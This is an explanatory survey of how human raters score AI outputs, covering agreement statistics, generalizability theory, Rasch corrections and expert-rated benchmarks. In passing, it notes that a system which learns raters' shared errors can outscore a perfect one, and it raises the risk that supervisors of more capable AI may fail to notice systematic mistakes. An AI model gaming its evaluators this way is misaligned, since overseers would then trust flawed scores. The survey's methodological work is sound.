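# Human Judgment as Ground Truth: Reliability and Validity in the Evaluation of AI Systems

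## Basic concepts of scoring by human judgment

Human evaluation measures an AI system by having people read its outputs and judge them. Developers and researchers use it where no answer key exists, as with medical advice, plans for scientific experiments, or a chatbot's reply to someone who asks how poisons work. The person judging, called a rater, scores an output or picks the better of two. The evaluators then treat that judgment as the correct answer, or gold label. Their claims about the system's accuracy or safety all depend on these labels, so it matters whether other raters would have given the same ones and whether the labels are right.

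A small example shows how a score comes about. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on someone's computer, receives the instruction "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." It is about to delete a thumbnail image permanently. Should it ask the user first? Moving the image to the Trash, where the user could restore it for 30 days, would reasonably follow the instruction. Permanent deletion may or may not, and nothing in the folder or the instruction settles the question.

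In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave three computer-science students 156 short scenarios of this sort. Each student independently chose one of four responses for the agent: act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. If at least two students chose the same response, it became the scenario's label. For example, when two students choose "ask for permission" and the third would let the agent delete the thumbnail, a model that deletes the thumbnail loses the point.

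The students were unanimous on 79 scenarios and split two to one on 70. The other seven have no label because no response had a majority. Nearly half of the labels therefore depended on a single vote. Ten language models scored between 50.6% and 73.4% against the majority labels. Claude Sonnet 5's score changed by up to 25.3 points depending on which student was used as the reference, though the ranking of the models stayed much the same. Pochampally calls the labels an "informed reference point" rather than ground truth.

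### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Tasks vary in how much they leave to the rater. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction from a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good.

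The same research project can be crisp or fuzzy, depending on how its designers set it up. In August 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that look for ways to remove one fault at a time from a language model. The agents try a method, train the model for about half an hour, and score the result on safety benchmarks, so no person has to judge whether the fix works. Much work that looks crisp still involves fuzzy choices. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when an agent searches for inputs that make a model misbehave, someone or something must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did. Test designers also tend to leave out fuzzy tasks because they are expensive to grade. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* criticises HCAST, a collection of software tasks, for this and warns that such benchmarks may overestimate what AI systems can do on long projects.

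Human judgment can be reliable on fuzzy tasks. Hardly anyone could write down the rule by which they recognise a bus in a photograph, yet people recognise buses very well. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add a further term, the hard-to-supervise task, for a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Systematic errors are harder to detect than random ones, which often make raters disagree. If a whole profession shares a bias, a second rater will repeat the first rater's error.

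Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which 19th-century physicists widely believed light waves travelled. A poll of physicists in 1880 would presumably have found excellent agreement that it existed. Physicists gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. They were able to correct their mistake because experiments could contradict them. Bowkis and colleagues build on this point to argue that, with AI systems more capable than their supervisors, such a correction might come too late.

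Whether a task is hard to supervise depends partly on who supervises it. Some tasks, probably including checking a drug dose, are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for a layperson. Others are hard for specialists too. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2025) that the company had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks" despite devoting a good part of that year's supervision research to them. He added that he and his colleagues do not know how to reliably evaluate research taste, the sense of which projects are worth doing.

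### Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons

Raters can judge outputs one at a time or against each other. In absolute scoring, the rater gives each output a mark, often from 1 to 5, or a verdict such as acceptable or unacceptable. A rubric divides the mark into several dimensions, each with written criteria. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of these methods, recommends pairwise comparison where raters struggle to apply a scale consistently, and yes-or-no verdicts where the distinction is sharp, though these verdicts lose nuance.

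Raters use the same scale differently, so one may give a 4 to an output that another gives a 3. Psychometricians say that a rater who consistently marks lower than colleagues has high severity. In a table of absolute scores, severity looks the same as low quality unless someone estimates how much of the variation comes from the raters and how much from the outputs. In a pairwise comparison, the same person judges both outputs, so severity largely cancels out.

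The comparison cannot show whether either output is good. For example, a rater may prefer one of two replies to a suicidal user even though both are harmful.

Researchers can convert scores into preferences but cannot recover scores from preferences. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers mark research proposals from 1 to 5 and counted the proposal with the higher mark as the preferred one. This method yields comparisons between proposals that no single person has read side by side. It also reintroduces differences in rater severity, so a proposal that a harsh rater marks 3 loses to a worse one that a lenient rater marks 4.

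### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which ratings would stay the same if the raters, the items or the day were different. Validity is the degree to which ratings reflect the quality evaluators want to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

Reliability is easier to check than validity because it takes only a second set of ratings, while validity requires something outside the ratings to compare them with. High reliability does not guarantee that ratings are valid, but low reliability limits validity, because a verdict that changes with every rater cannot reflect the output's quality.

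The early years of the TREC Web Track, a shared test for web search systems, provide an example of a validity failure. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) describes how several teams tried using the hyperlinks between pages and concluded that these did not help and probably did harm. Hyperlinks are extremely helpful in web search, but the test's tasks and relevance criteria did not represent how people used the web. More raters, or more careful ones, would not have corrected the conclusion, because the fault lay in what the organisers had asked them to judge.

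It also matters who does the judging. Thomas and colleagues reserve "gold" for an assessor who knows the subject and had the original need, such as the person who typed the query and wanted the answer. A hired assessor who has the expertise but not the need is "silver", and one who has neither is "bronze". By this standard, many labels called gold in AI evaluation are not gold. None of Pochampally's three students, for example, owned the Downloads folder. The difference can be large. In earlier work by Thomas and colleagues, a language model matched searchers' own judgments more often than hired human assessors did. This finding is as much about the assessors as about the model, and it was possible only because the researchers had the searchers' judgments for comparison.

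A rating can be valid for one purpose but not for another. For example, a user's reported satisfaction with an answer is good evidence of how helpful it seemed to them but poor evidence of whether it was true.

Even when the labels are sensible, high agreement with them may not measure the ability in question. To show this, Pochampally wrote a three-line keyword rule after looking at the test scenarios. The rule tells the agent to ask first if certain risky words appear outside the user's instruction, to request a fact if certain phrases suggest one is missing, and otherwise to act. It matched the students' labels on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten language models. But *DelegationBench* also contains 48 pairs of scenarios that differ in a single feature, such as whether the user can undo the action. The rule changed its decision in 9 of these pairs (19%), while the models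 shifted in the intended direction in 46% to 71% of them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, is the simplest measure of reliability, and it can flatter. Two raters who answer "safe" to nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, whether or not they read the items. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, gives the formula:

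κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the agreement that would result if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping the same proportion of each label. Multiplying the two raters' proportions for each label and adding the products gives this value. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

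*DelegationBench* contains a case in which raw agreement is high but kappa is low. Two reviewers separately checked the same 200 tool calls, which are the commands an agent issues to operate software, and marked whether each was correct. One reviewer marked 197 correct and 3 uncertain. The other marked 192 correct and 8 incorrect. Their labels matched on 191 calls, or 95.5%. If they had assigned labels at random in these proportions, both would be expected to say "correct" on 0.985 × 0.96 = 94.6% of calls. No other label adds to this chance agreement, because the first reviewer never chose "incorrect" and the second never chose "uncertain". Kappa is therefore (0.955 − 0.9456) / (1 − 0.9456), or 0.173.

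The totals are enough to reconstruct how the labels fell:

| | Second reviewer: correct | Second reviewer: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: correct | 191 | 6 |
| First reviewer: uncertain | 1 | 2 |

The two reviewers agreed on 95.5% of the calls, but all of that agreement was on the 191 calls that neither of them doubted. At least one reviewer doubted each of the other nine, and they didn't choose the same label for any of them. The agreement rate is therefore almost useless to anyone who wants to find faulty calls. The reviewers turned out to disagree about what "correct" means when a call does something other than the intended action, such as a safer substitute, and Pochampally decided not to rely on the correctness labels.

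The low kappa was a good reason for caution, but 0.173 makes the reviewers' agreement look worse than it was. Given how often each reviewer said "correct", their labels could have matched on at most 192 of the 200 calls, which limits kappa to 0.26. Counting "uncertain" and "incorrect" as one label turns two more calls into agreements and doubles kappa to 0.35. The reviewers also judged whether each of the same 200 calls did materially the same thing as the intended action. They agreed on 97.0% of the calls, with a kappa of 0.687. Raw agreement was only 1.5 points higher than on the first question, but kappa was four times as high, chiefly because this time both reviewers marked six of the same calls as not equivalent.

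James discusses this behaviour under its usual name, the kappa paradox. When one label dominates, kappa can be low even though raters nearly always agree. Statisticians have proposed other corrections for chance. Bennett's S, from 1954, is calculated as if chance would spread the labels evenly over all the categories. For the correctness labels, which have three categories, it gives 0.93. Gwet's AC1, a later measure designed for lopsided labels, gives about 0.95. Kappa for the same 200 pairs of labels is 0.17, and the other two measures differ from it only in how they calculate chance agreement.

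This is a good reason to distrust fixed cut-offs. Many researchers grade kappa on a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which labels 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" agreement and 0 to 0.20 "slight". James notes that these thresholds are not universally accepted. A reader learns more from the table of counts than from the adjectives, because the thresholds ignore both how common each label is and sampling error. When raters choose between two outputs shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so raters who agree on 68% of pairs have a kappa of 0.36, twice that of the reviewers who agreed on 95.5% of calls. The 95% interval around Pochampally's 0.687 runs from 0.451 to 0.868, or from "moderate" to "almost perfect", since the estimate depends on a handful of unusual calls. Half of the 200 calls had already passed an automatic check for an exact match with the intended action, and both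 reviewers judged all 100 of those equivalent. Kappa is undefined for that half, because the formula divides zero by zero.

Krippendorff's alpha is the other common coefficient in this literature. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Basic kappa requires two raters who have both labelled every item, whereas alpha works with any number of raters and allows missing labels. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 counts for less than a 1 against a 5. The three students who labelled the 156 scenarios agreed more about whether to stop the agent than about why. Their alpha was 0.543 when the only question was whether the agent should act, and 0.437 across the four responses. Alpha is still subject to the paradox, and on the 200 correctness labels it is 0.165.

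### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that one of two outputs really is better, and that each rater picks it with probability p. If the raters err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p in terms of the agreement rate a gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. In the study by Baig and colleagues, for example, estimated agreement among researchers was 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion, and 77% for pairs in the finished benchmark.

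| Agreement on pairs | Kappa | Implied accuracy of one rater |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The table is encouraging at first sight. Raters who agree on only two pairs in three may each be right four times out of five, because a mistake by either rater can make them disagree.

The inference needs several assumptions, though, and some are doubtful. One is that raters do better than chance. The formula gives 68% agreement for both p = 0.80 and p = 0.20, so agreement alone cannot distinguish good judges from people who usually choose the worse output. Another is that all pairs are equally difficult. If half the pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so close that raters guess, agreement and average accuracy are both 75%, but the formula gives p = 0.85. Uneven difficulty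 always raises the estimate, so it makes sense to treat the implied p as an upper limit.

The question being judged must also have a correct answer. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike describes the truth as "out there somewhere", with researchers usually having only proxies for it, but concedes that fuzzy tasks may have no single correct answer. For a question of taste or manners, p may have no meaning, and James argues for keeping the spread of opinions instead of forcing one label. That would be a poor policy for a question such as whether two drugs are safe together. For such questions, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* treats disagreement among raters as a warning that calls for expert review or an external check.

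The most damaging assumption in inferring accuracy from agreement is that raters make errors independently. Suppose raters choose the better output 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs. The other quarter are misleading, perhaps because one output is long and confident but contains a mistake, and on these each rater chooses the better output only 20% of the time. Two raters will agree on 68% of the pairs in each group, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An evaluator who sees 68% agreement will infer an accuracy of 80%, but the true figure is 65%. If every rater chooses the worse output on the misleading pairs, agreement on those pairs reaches 100%.

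An error like this, which many raters make in the same way, is called a shared error. Hiring more raters does not remove it. A majority vote in a large panel corrects nearly all the accidental slips on the ordinary pairs but still gets nearly all the traps wrong. A common preference for longer answers would cause shared errors, as would a guideline that leads every rater to the same oversimplified reading. Shared errors can also involve automated metrics. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a search metric that agrees well with users' clicks, where both may reflect keywords in a page's title rather than its relevance.

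### The ceiling set by noisy labels

Errors in the gold labels also limit the score a system can get by choosing correctly. Suppose each label marks which output is better, and 80% of the labels are correct. A system that always picks the better output will then score only 80%. Evaluators who assume the labels are correct will wrongly count the other 20% as the system's errors.

If the labels are right with probability q and the system with probability s, and their errors are independent, the expected score is sq + (1 − s)(1 − q). Label errors therefore shrink the differences between systems' scores. With q at 0.80, a real ten-point difference in accuracy appears as a six-point difference in expected score, which is harder to distinguish from chance.

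Researchers have argued over whether agreement between humans is the highest score that a system can meaningfully reach. James sides with those who say it is not, and the arithmetic supports that view. If every rater is right 80% of the time, a second human will match the first one's labels on 68% of pairs, while a perfect system will match them on 80%. A system that beats the human figure may therefore be better than one human. In *DelegationBench*, any one student matched the other two on roughly 74% to 80% of scenarios, and the best model's 73.4% is just below that range. The room left for real improvement depends on how often the students were right, which cannot be determined from their agreement.

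The ceiling is also hard to locate because the labels and the raters who check them may not be equally accurate. The 77% agreement in Baig and colleagues' study implies an accuracy of 0.87 only if they are. But the labels may well be more accurate than the individual marks used for comparison, because they came from researchers who had discussed the proposals and felt confident, and were further filtered for large gaps in score. Labels that are right 95% of the time and checkers who are right 80% of the time would also agree on 77% of pairs. A perfect system would then score 95%, rather than the 87% it would score if labels and checkers were equally accurate. Statisticians who study medical diagnosis have long dealt with fallible reference tests, and *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends borrowing their methods, which treat the true state as unknown and estimate the errors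 of both the reference and the test.

When raters share errors, a perfect system's score is no longer a ceiling, because a system that makes the same errors can score higher. In the earlier example, a quarter of the pairs contain a trap. If a large panel of raters labels these pairs by majority vote, the labels are right on almost every ordinary pair and wrong on almost every trap. A perfect system then scores about 75%, while a system that has learned to fall into the same traps as the raters scores close to 100%.

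## Splitting rating variance by source: generalizability theory

A coefficient such as kappa or alpha combines all disagreement among raters into one number. Suppose one rater gives three AI systems the scores 5, 4 and 3, and a second gives them 4, 3 and 2. The second rater is one point harsher throughout but ranks the systems identically. A third rater gives them 4, 5 and 4. These scores also differ from the first rater's by one point on every system, but they put the second system on top. The second and third raters both have zero exact agreement with the first.

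Differences in harshness don't distort a ranking if every rater scores every system, and an analyst can correct for them. But disagreement about which system is best averages out only over more raters. Some errors don't show up as disagreement, such as a choice of items that happens to suit one system. In *All that Glitters*, a study of ratings of classroom teaching, Hardy warns that errors in "gold" labels can escape the usual measures of label quality.

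Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, separates these sources of error. The analyst treats the items and raters in a study as samples from larger sets that the evaluators could have used, and estimates how much the scores would change with different samples.

### The crossed design and its seven components

The easiest data to analyse come from a crossed design, in which every system responds to the same items and every rater scores every response. An item here is a prompt or task, so each rater scores one output per system for it. The analyst writes each score as a sum:

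score = overall mean + system + item + rater + (system × item) + (system × rater) + (item × rater) + residual

Each term after the overall mean has a variance, called a variance component. The figures below are invented, for ratings on a five-point scale.

| Component | What it covers | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| System | Some systems are better than others on average | 0.10 |
| Item | Some items get higher scores, whichever system responds | 0.20 |
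| Rater | Some raters are more severe than others | 0.15 |
| System × item | A system does unusually well or badly on particular items | 0.20 |
| System × rater | A rater likes a particular system more or less than other raters do | 0.05 |
| Item × rater | A rater is unusually harsh or lenient on particular items | 0.10 |
| Residual | Everything else, including slips | 0.60 |

The variances add up to 1.40, and real differences between systems make up 7% of that. A single rating is therefore very weak evidence about a system, but averaging many ratings gives better evidence because it shrinks the other components.

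The residual mixes a rater's lasting reactions to particular outputs with random error, and a single round of ratings cannot separate them. If a rater gives one output a surprisingly low score, the rater may have a lasting objection to it or may have been inattentive. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, explains that an analyst can separate such effects only with repeated observations of the same combination, which here means asking the same rater to score the same output again.

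A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the components, usually by analysis of variance. The analyst cannot simply take the spread of the systems' average scores as the system variance, because those averages also differ through the luck of which items and raters were in the study. The method subtracts that luck. It starts from mean squares (MS), which measure how far a set of averages spread out, scaled up by the number of scores behind each average. With n_i items and n_r raters, two of the estimates are:

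system variance = (MS_system − MS_system×item − MS_system×rater + MS_residual) / (n_i × n_r)

system × rater variance = (MS_system×rater − MS_residual) / n_i

The first formula adds the residual back because both subtracted terms contain it, so subtracting them removes it one time too many.

### Predicting reliability for other designs

A decision study, or D study, uses these components to predict how reliable the average scores would be with other numbers of items and raters. If only the ranking matters, three components cause error:

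relative error = (system × item)/n_i + (system × rater)/n_r + residual/(n_i × n_r)

generalizability coefficient = system / (system + relative error)

The item and rater components are missing because a hard item or a severe rater lowers every system's average by the same amount. They matter when someone compares a score with a fixed standard, for example a rule that a system must average 4 out of 5 before release. For such decisions, *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* recommends a second coefficient with a larger error term:

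absolute error = relative error + item/n_i + rater/n_r + (item × rater)/(n_i × n_r)

dependability coefficient = system / (system + absolute error)

With 50 items and 3 raters, the relative error in the example is 0.20/50 + 0.05/3 + 0.60/150 = 0.0247. The generalizability coefficient is 0.10/0.1247, or 0.80, which many researchers accept as reliable enough. The absolute error is 0.0793, of which 0.05 comes from rater severity. Dependability is therefore only 0.56. The same ratings are fairly good for ranking the systems but poor for deciding whether any of them meets a standard.

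| Items | Raters | Ratings per system | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 3 | 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Adding seven raters raises generalizability by eleven points, while using ten times as many items raises it by only five and takes three times as many ratings. Adding raters helps more because the formula divides the system × rater term by the number of raters alone. If one of the three raters dislikes bullet points and one system uses them constantly, that rater will mark the system down on the 500th item just as on the first. More items measure the rater's dislike more precisely but don't remove it. With 3 raters and unlimited items, the relative error is still 0.05/3, and generalizability cannot rise above 0.86.

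The evaluator can also spread the same number of ratings over more people. Suppose each of the 50 items gets its own three raters, who score every system's output on that item. Each system still gets 150 ratings, but from 150 people, so the system × rater term shrinks to 0.05/150. Generalizability rises to 0.92 and dependability to 0.88. The drawback is having to recruit and train 150 raters.

If each system instead has its own panel of three, differences in rater severity no longer cancel out of the ranking. A system can come last just because it drew the harshest panel, and generalizability falls from 0.80 to 0.57.

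Raters who rank people almost equally well can still differ widely in how many they judge to meet a standard. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 language models with different wordings and scoring methods to make 880 raters, and had them score 189 interviews for depression. Two models ranked the participants almost equally well, as measured against the participants' own questionnaires, but at the same cut-off one would flag 24 people in every 100 and the other 80.

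A D study starts from estimates of the variance components. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends getting them from a small pilot that covers the factors that will vary in real use. For human ratings, this would mean having several raters score the same few dozen outputs before the main study.

### Three decompositions of human ratings

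Stable differences in severity between raters accounted for 27% of the variance in ratings of how authentic language-teaching tasks were, and 33% in ratings of whether the criteria for marking them were adequate. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) asked 221 education practitioners in 45 countries to make both judgments on five-point scales. The practitioners were rating the tasks in a new benchmark, not AI outputs. They gave 1,447 ratings on 474 tasks, or about three per task.

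On both scales, this amounts to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points between raters. These differences in severity add an error of less than 0.03 points to the average over all 221 practitioners, but they typically shift the average for a single task with three raters by 0.23 points. Edgell and colleagues sensibly put more trust in averages over whole areas of teaching than in the scores of individual tasks.

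The other 67% to 73% of the variance is harder to interpret because the statistical model had a term for raters but none for tasks. This remainder mixes real differences between tasks, raters' reactions to particular tasks, and noise. Edgell and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that the practitioners were tracking a shared signal of quality, but pure noise would have left one just as large, and Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings did not show strong agreement.

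Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, estimated all seven components, with students in the place of AI systems. Thirty American college students of Mandarin each wrote two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained examiners scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6, as did seven language models. The examiners' overall scores had these components:

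| Component | Stories | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 |
| Prompt | 0.090 | 0.103 |
| Examiner | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Student × prompt | 0.093 | 0.297 |
| Student × examiner | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| Prompt × examiner | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 |

Researchers would usually report reliability here as the correlation between the two examiners' scores for the same prompt, which Song and colleagues put at 0.75 for the stories and 0.85 for the emails. But a student who answers one email well may answer the next one badly, as the student × prompt variance of 0.297 shows. Because both examiners read the same email, the correlation includes this unevenness as if it were a real difference between students. When Song and colleagues treated the prompts as a sample too, the coefficients for one examiner and one prompt fell to 0.57 for stories and 0.54 for emails, which made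 the email scores slightly less reliable than the story scores.

With two examiners and two prompts of each type, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81. A third examiner added little. For the emails alone, the variance components imply that an unlimited number of examiners would raise the coefficient only from 0.72 to 0.77 if students still answered two prompts. Adding more emails per student would be more worthwhile than adding examiners.

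With two raters and two prompts, the seven language models' scores gave a coefficient of 0.71, so the human scores were better for ranking students. The human advantage depends partly on the choice of coefficient. On the stories, generalizability was 0.755 for the examiners and 0.646 for the models, but dependability, calculated from the published components, was about 0.61 and 0.59. The gap is smaller for dependability because the examiners differed from each other in severity more than the models did, and their scores also varied more with the difficulty of the prompt.

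In the third study, the main problem was that the raters disagreed about the systems. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summed up the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored all eight models on 290 sentences, for a total of 6,960 ratings in a fully crossed design. The mean square was 11.85 for systems and 20.25 for system × rater, so the models' averages differed less than the raters' disagreement about the models would predict.

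The leaderboard therefore depended heavily on which raters were included. When Sadab and Sakhawat left out one rater at a time, the winner changed in two cases out of three, and Claude 3 Haiku came first with one pair of raters and last with another. The raters disagreed partly about length. One rater's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of emojis, while another's had a correlation of −0.26. Even so, a conventional test on the averaged scores found 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models statistically significant.

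Sadab and Sakhawat calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.336. They estimated that reaching 0.80 with the same sentences would take 27 raters, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough. Even these figures are optimistic. Sadab and Sakhawat treated the eight models as a fixed set, and their coefficient is close to the value obtained by counting the whole spread of the models' average scores as real differences between models. The formula for system variance given earlier would first subtract the part due to the raters. Here that makes the estimate negative, since 11.85 − 20.25 + 0.64 (the residual) is −7.76 even before the system × item term is subtracted.

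A true variance cannot be negative, so analysts usually set a negative estimate to zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) does in a study of automated essay scoring. The generalizability coefficient for the emoji ratings is then also zero, and by the formula, no number of raters would be enough. The three raters disagree too much for us to tell whether the eight models differ in quality, so the zero estimate does not mean that the models are equally good.

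### Estimating each rater's severity

Generalizability theory gives the spread of severity across raters but leaves everyone's scores as they are. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each rater is and adjusts the scores accordingly. It belongs to item response theory, a family of models that psychometricians use to infer a hidden quality, such as mathematical ability, from answers or ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, write the model as:

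log [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses one score rather than the score just below it. On the right, θ is the quality of the output, δ the difficulty of the criterion, α the severity of the rater, and τ_k the threshold for moving up to score k. If the odds that an average rater gives an output a 4 rather than a 3 are 2.7 to 1, the odds for a rater one unit more severe are even. Software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and θ is the corrected score.

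The correction depends on overlap in what raters score. If one group scores only system A and another only system B, lower scores for B may mean that B is worse or that its raters are harsher, and no statistical model can distinguish these explanations. Ratings from people who have scored both systems make that possible. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, suggest three to five ratings per output, arranged so that no group of raters works on a separate set of items.

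The basic model gives each rater one severity for all systems, so it has no system × rater term. It would therefore have helped little with the emoji leaderboard, where every rater scored every model and severity cancelled out of the ranking. It is most useful when different raters score different outputs, as often happens when a company divides a large batch among its annotators.

The thresholds can show whether a scale's steps mean what their labels suggest. Agreement coefficients cannot show this, because raters can agree well even when the steps do not match their labels. If a scale works properly, "strongly agree" has a higher threshold than "agree". Sachdeva and Boudol studied a collection of social media comments that thousands of people had rated for hatefulness by answering ten questions. On the question about genocide, the human raters' thresholds were so poor that the collection's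 creators had reduced the five possible answers to two. Sachdeva and Boudol gave the original questions to nine language models. On the question about violence, the models' alpha was 0.758, which many researchers would find acceptable, but their thresholds were out of order.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a Rasch model to human ratings that OpenAI had published with its research on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, factual accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including language models trained in various ways, human writers, and a rule that copied the first three sentences of the article. Agreement between raters was modest, with a weighted kappa between 0.31 and 0.50 depending on the criterion. Some raters were consistently lenient and others severe. Rater 10 was severe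 and also kept to the middle of the scale.

The correction changed the ranking. T5 had the highest raw average of the language models, followed by a model trained on summaries of the same kind of news article. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved above both, and above the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages misrepresent how the systems compare, because lenient raters raised some systems' scores and harsh raters lowered others'.

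There are reasons to doubt this explanation. Most of the raters scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a severe rater should have lowered all 19 averages by about the same amount. One of the human-feedback models also gained a place under a simpler item response model with no rater terms, so rater correction cannot account for all of the changes in ranking. In addition, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate model for each source of summaries because they could not estimate a joint one. Separate fits have no common zero point unless an analyst adds one, and without it a higher corrected score need not mean a better summary. They call the work a proof of concept. It shows that the choice of scoring model can change which system ranks first, but the evidence that the new top system is better remains weak.

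Such difficulties may be common when researchers borrow these methods from educational testing. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard estimation methods. For example, a school exam may have thousands of candidates, while an AI evaluation may compare eight systems.

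### Small panels, convenient raters and shared error

The calculations in a G study assume that the raters are a random sample from an infinite universe of interchangeable raters, as *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* explains. People who evaluate AI systems seldom draw such a sample. About half of the L2-Bench practitioners, for example, came from a single institution's panel of teachers. A coefficient from such a group applies to other raters who might have come from the same place. If the emoji researchers hired 24 more raters from another country or age group, the variance components estimated from the first three raters might no longer hold.

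*Beyond classical metrics* notes that reliability always depends on the conditions over which a researcher wants to generalise. If all the ratings were made in one week, for instance, the analysis has no variance component for changes in rater severity over time, so the coefficient does not apply to ratings made a year later.

Small panels also make the rater components hard to estimate, however many items each rater scores. The three emoji raters gave average scores of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, which implies a severity variance of about 0.58. If severity is normally distributed, the 95% interval around a variance estimated from three raters runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times the estimate, or from 0.16 to 23 here. The upper end is impossible on a five-point scale. With two raters, as in the essay study, the upper limit is about 1,000 times the estimate. The system × rater component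 can be estimated somewhat better because each additional system adds information about it, but it too depends on a handful of people. A D study that predicts the reliability of 27 raters from the scores of three is therefore a rough guide.

More raters would solve that problem but would not remove shared error. If all the raters prefer longer answers, for example, the analysis counts that preference as system variance, the part of the formula that represents true differences between systems. The emoji study revealed the effect of length partly because its three raters differed in how much they cared about it. If all three had rewarded extra emojis equally, the generalizability coefficient would have been higher and the leaderboard would have looked sound.

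Lin tested how closely consistency was related to validity, using the participants' questionnaires as an outside standard. The language-model raters scored the separate symptoms of depression very consistently, with a median coefficient of 0.91, but across the 880 raters, this consistency had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.02).

The generalizability coefficient can be high even when much of the system variance comes from a preference that the raters share. Suppose that in the worked example, half of the system variance (0.05 out of 0.10) comes from a shared preference for long answers that is unrelated to quality. With 50 items and 3 raters, the coefficient is still 0.80, but only 40% of the variance in the systems' average scores reflects quality. Ten raters raise the coefficient to 0.91 and the share that reflects quality to 45%. With unlimited items and raters, the coefficient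 reaches 1, but half of the variance still comes from the preference for length.

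## Expert ratings of open-ended work

Evaluators turn to specialists when a task is too technical for a layperson to judge, but specialists in the same field can disagree about which work is better. Ten AI safety researchers independently scored AI-written research proposals in their field. When two researchers both had a preference between two proposals, they preferred the same one 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This result casts doubt on the usual assumption that people trained in the same field will recognise good work in it.

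These ten were the raters for TASTE, the benchmark by Baig and colleagues whose finished pairs reach an estimated 77% agreement. The rise from 53% came mostly from discarding judgments and partly from discussion among the raters.

### How the researchers scored the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was what research could help anticipate attacks on a monitoring system beyond those its testers had thought of. An automated process chose each question's three proposals from 80 drafts, partly because they resembled proposals by human researchers. This selection probably made it harder for raters to agree, because it removed many of the weak drafts that everyone would have marked down.

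The raters had six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Baig and colleagues recruited them through MATS, a research fellowship, and Constellation, a research centre, and paid them professional rates. The raters marked each proposal from 1 to 5, where 1 meant a typical idea from a language model and 5 meant an idea at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, they also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The rubric's instructions were to judge each proposal as a research project and not to dwell on how closely it answered the question.

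Four researchers scored every proposal, first alone and then in two pairs. They had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, then an hour to discuss them with a partner and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each rater's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, since partners may agree only because one persuaded the other.

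### Discussion and confidence

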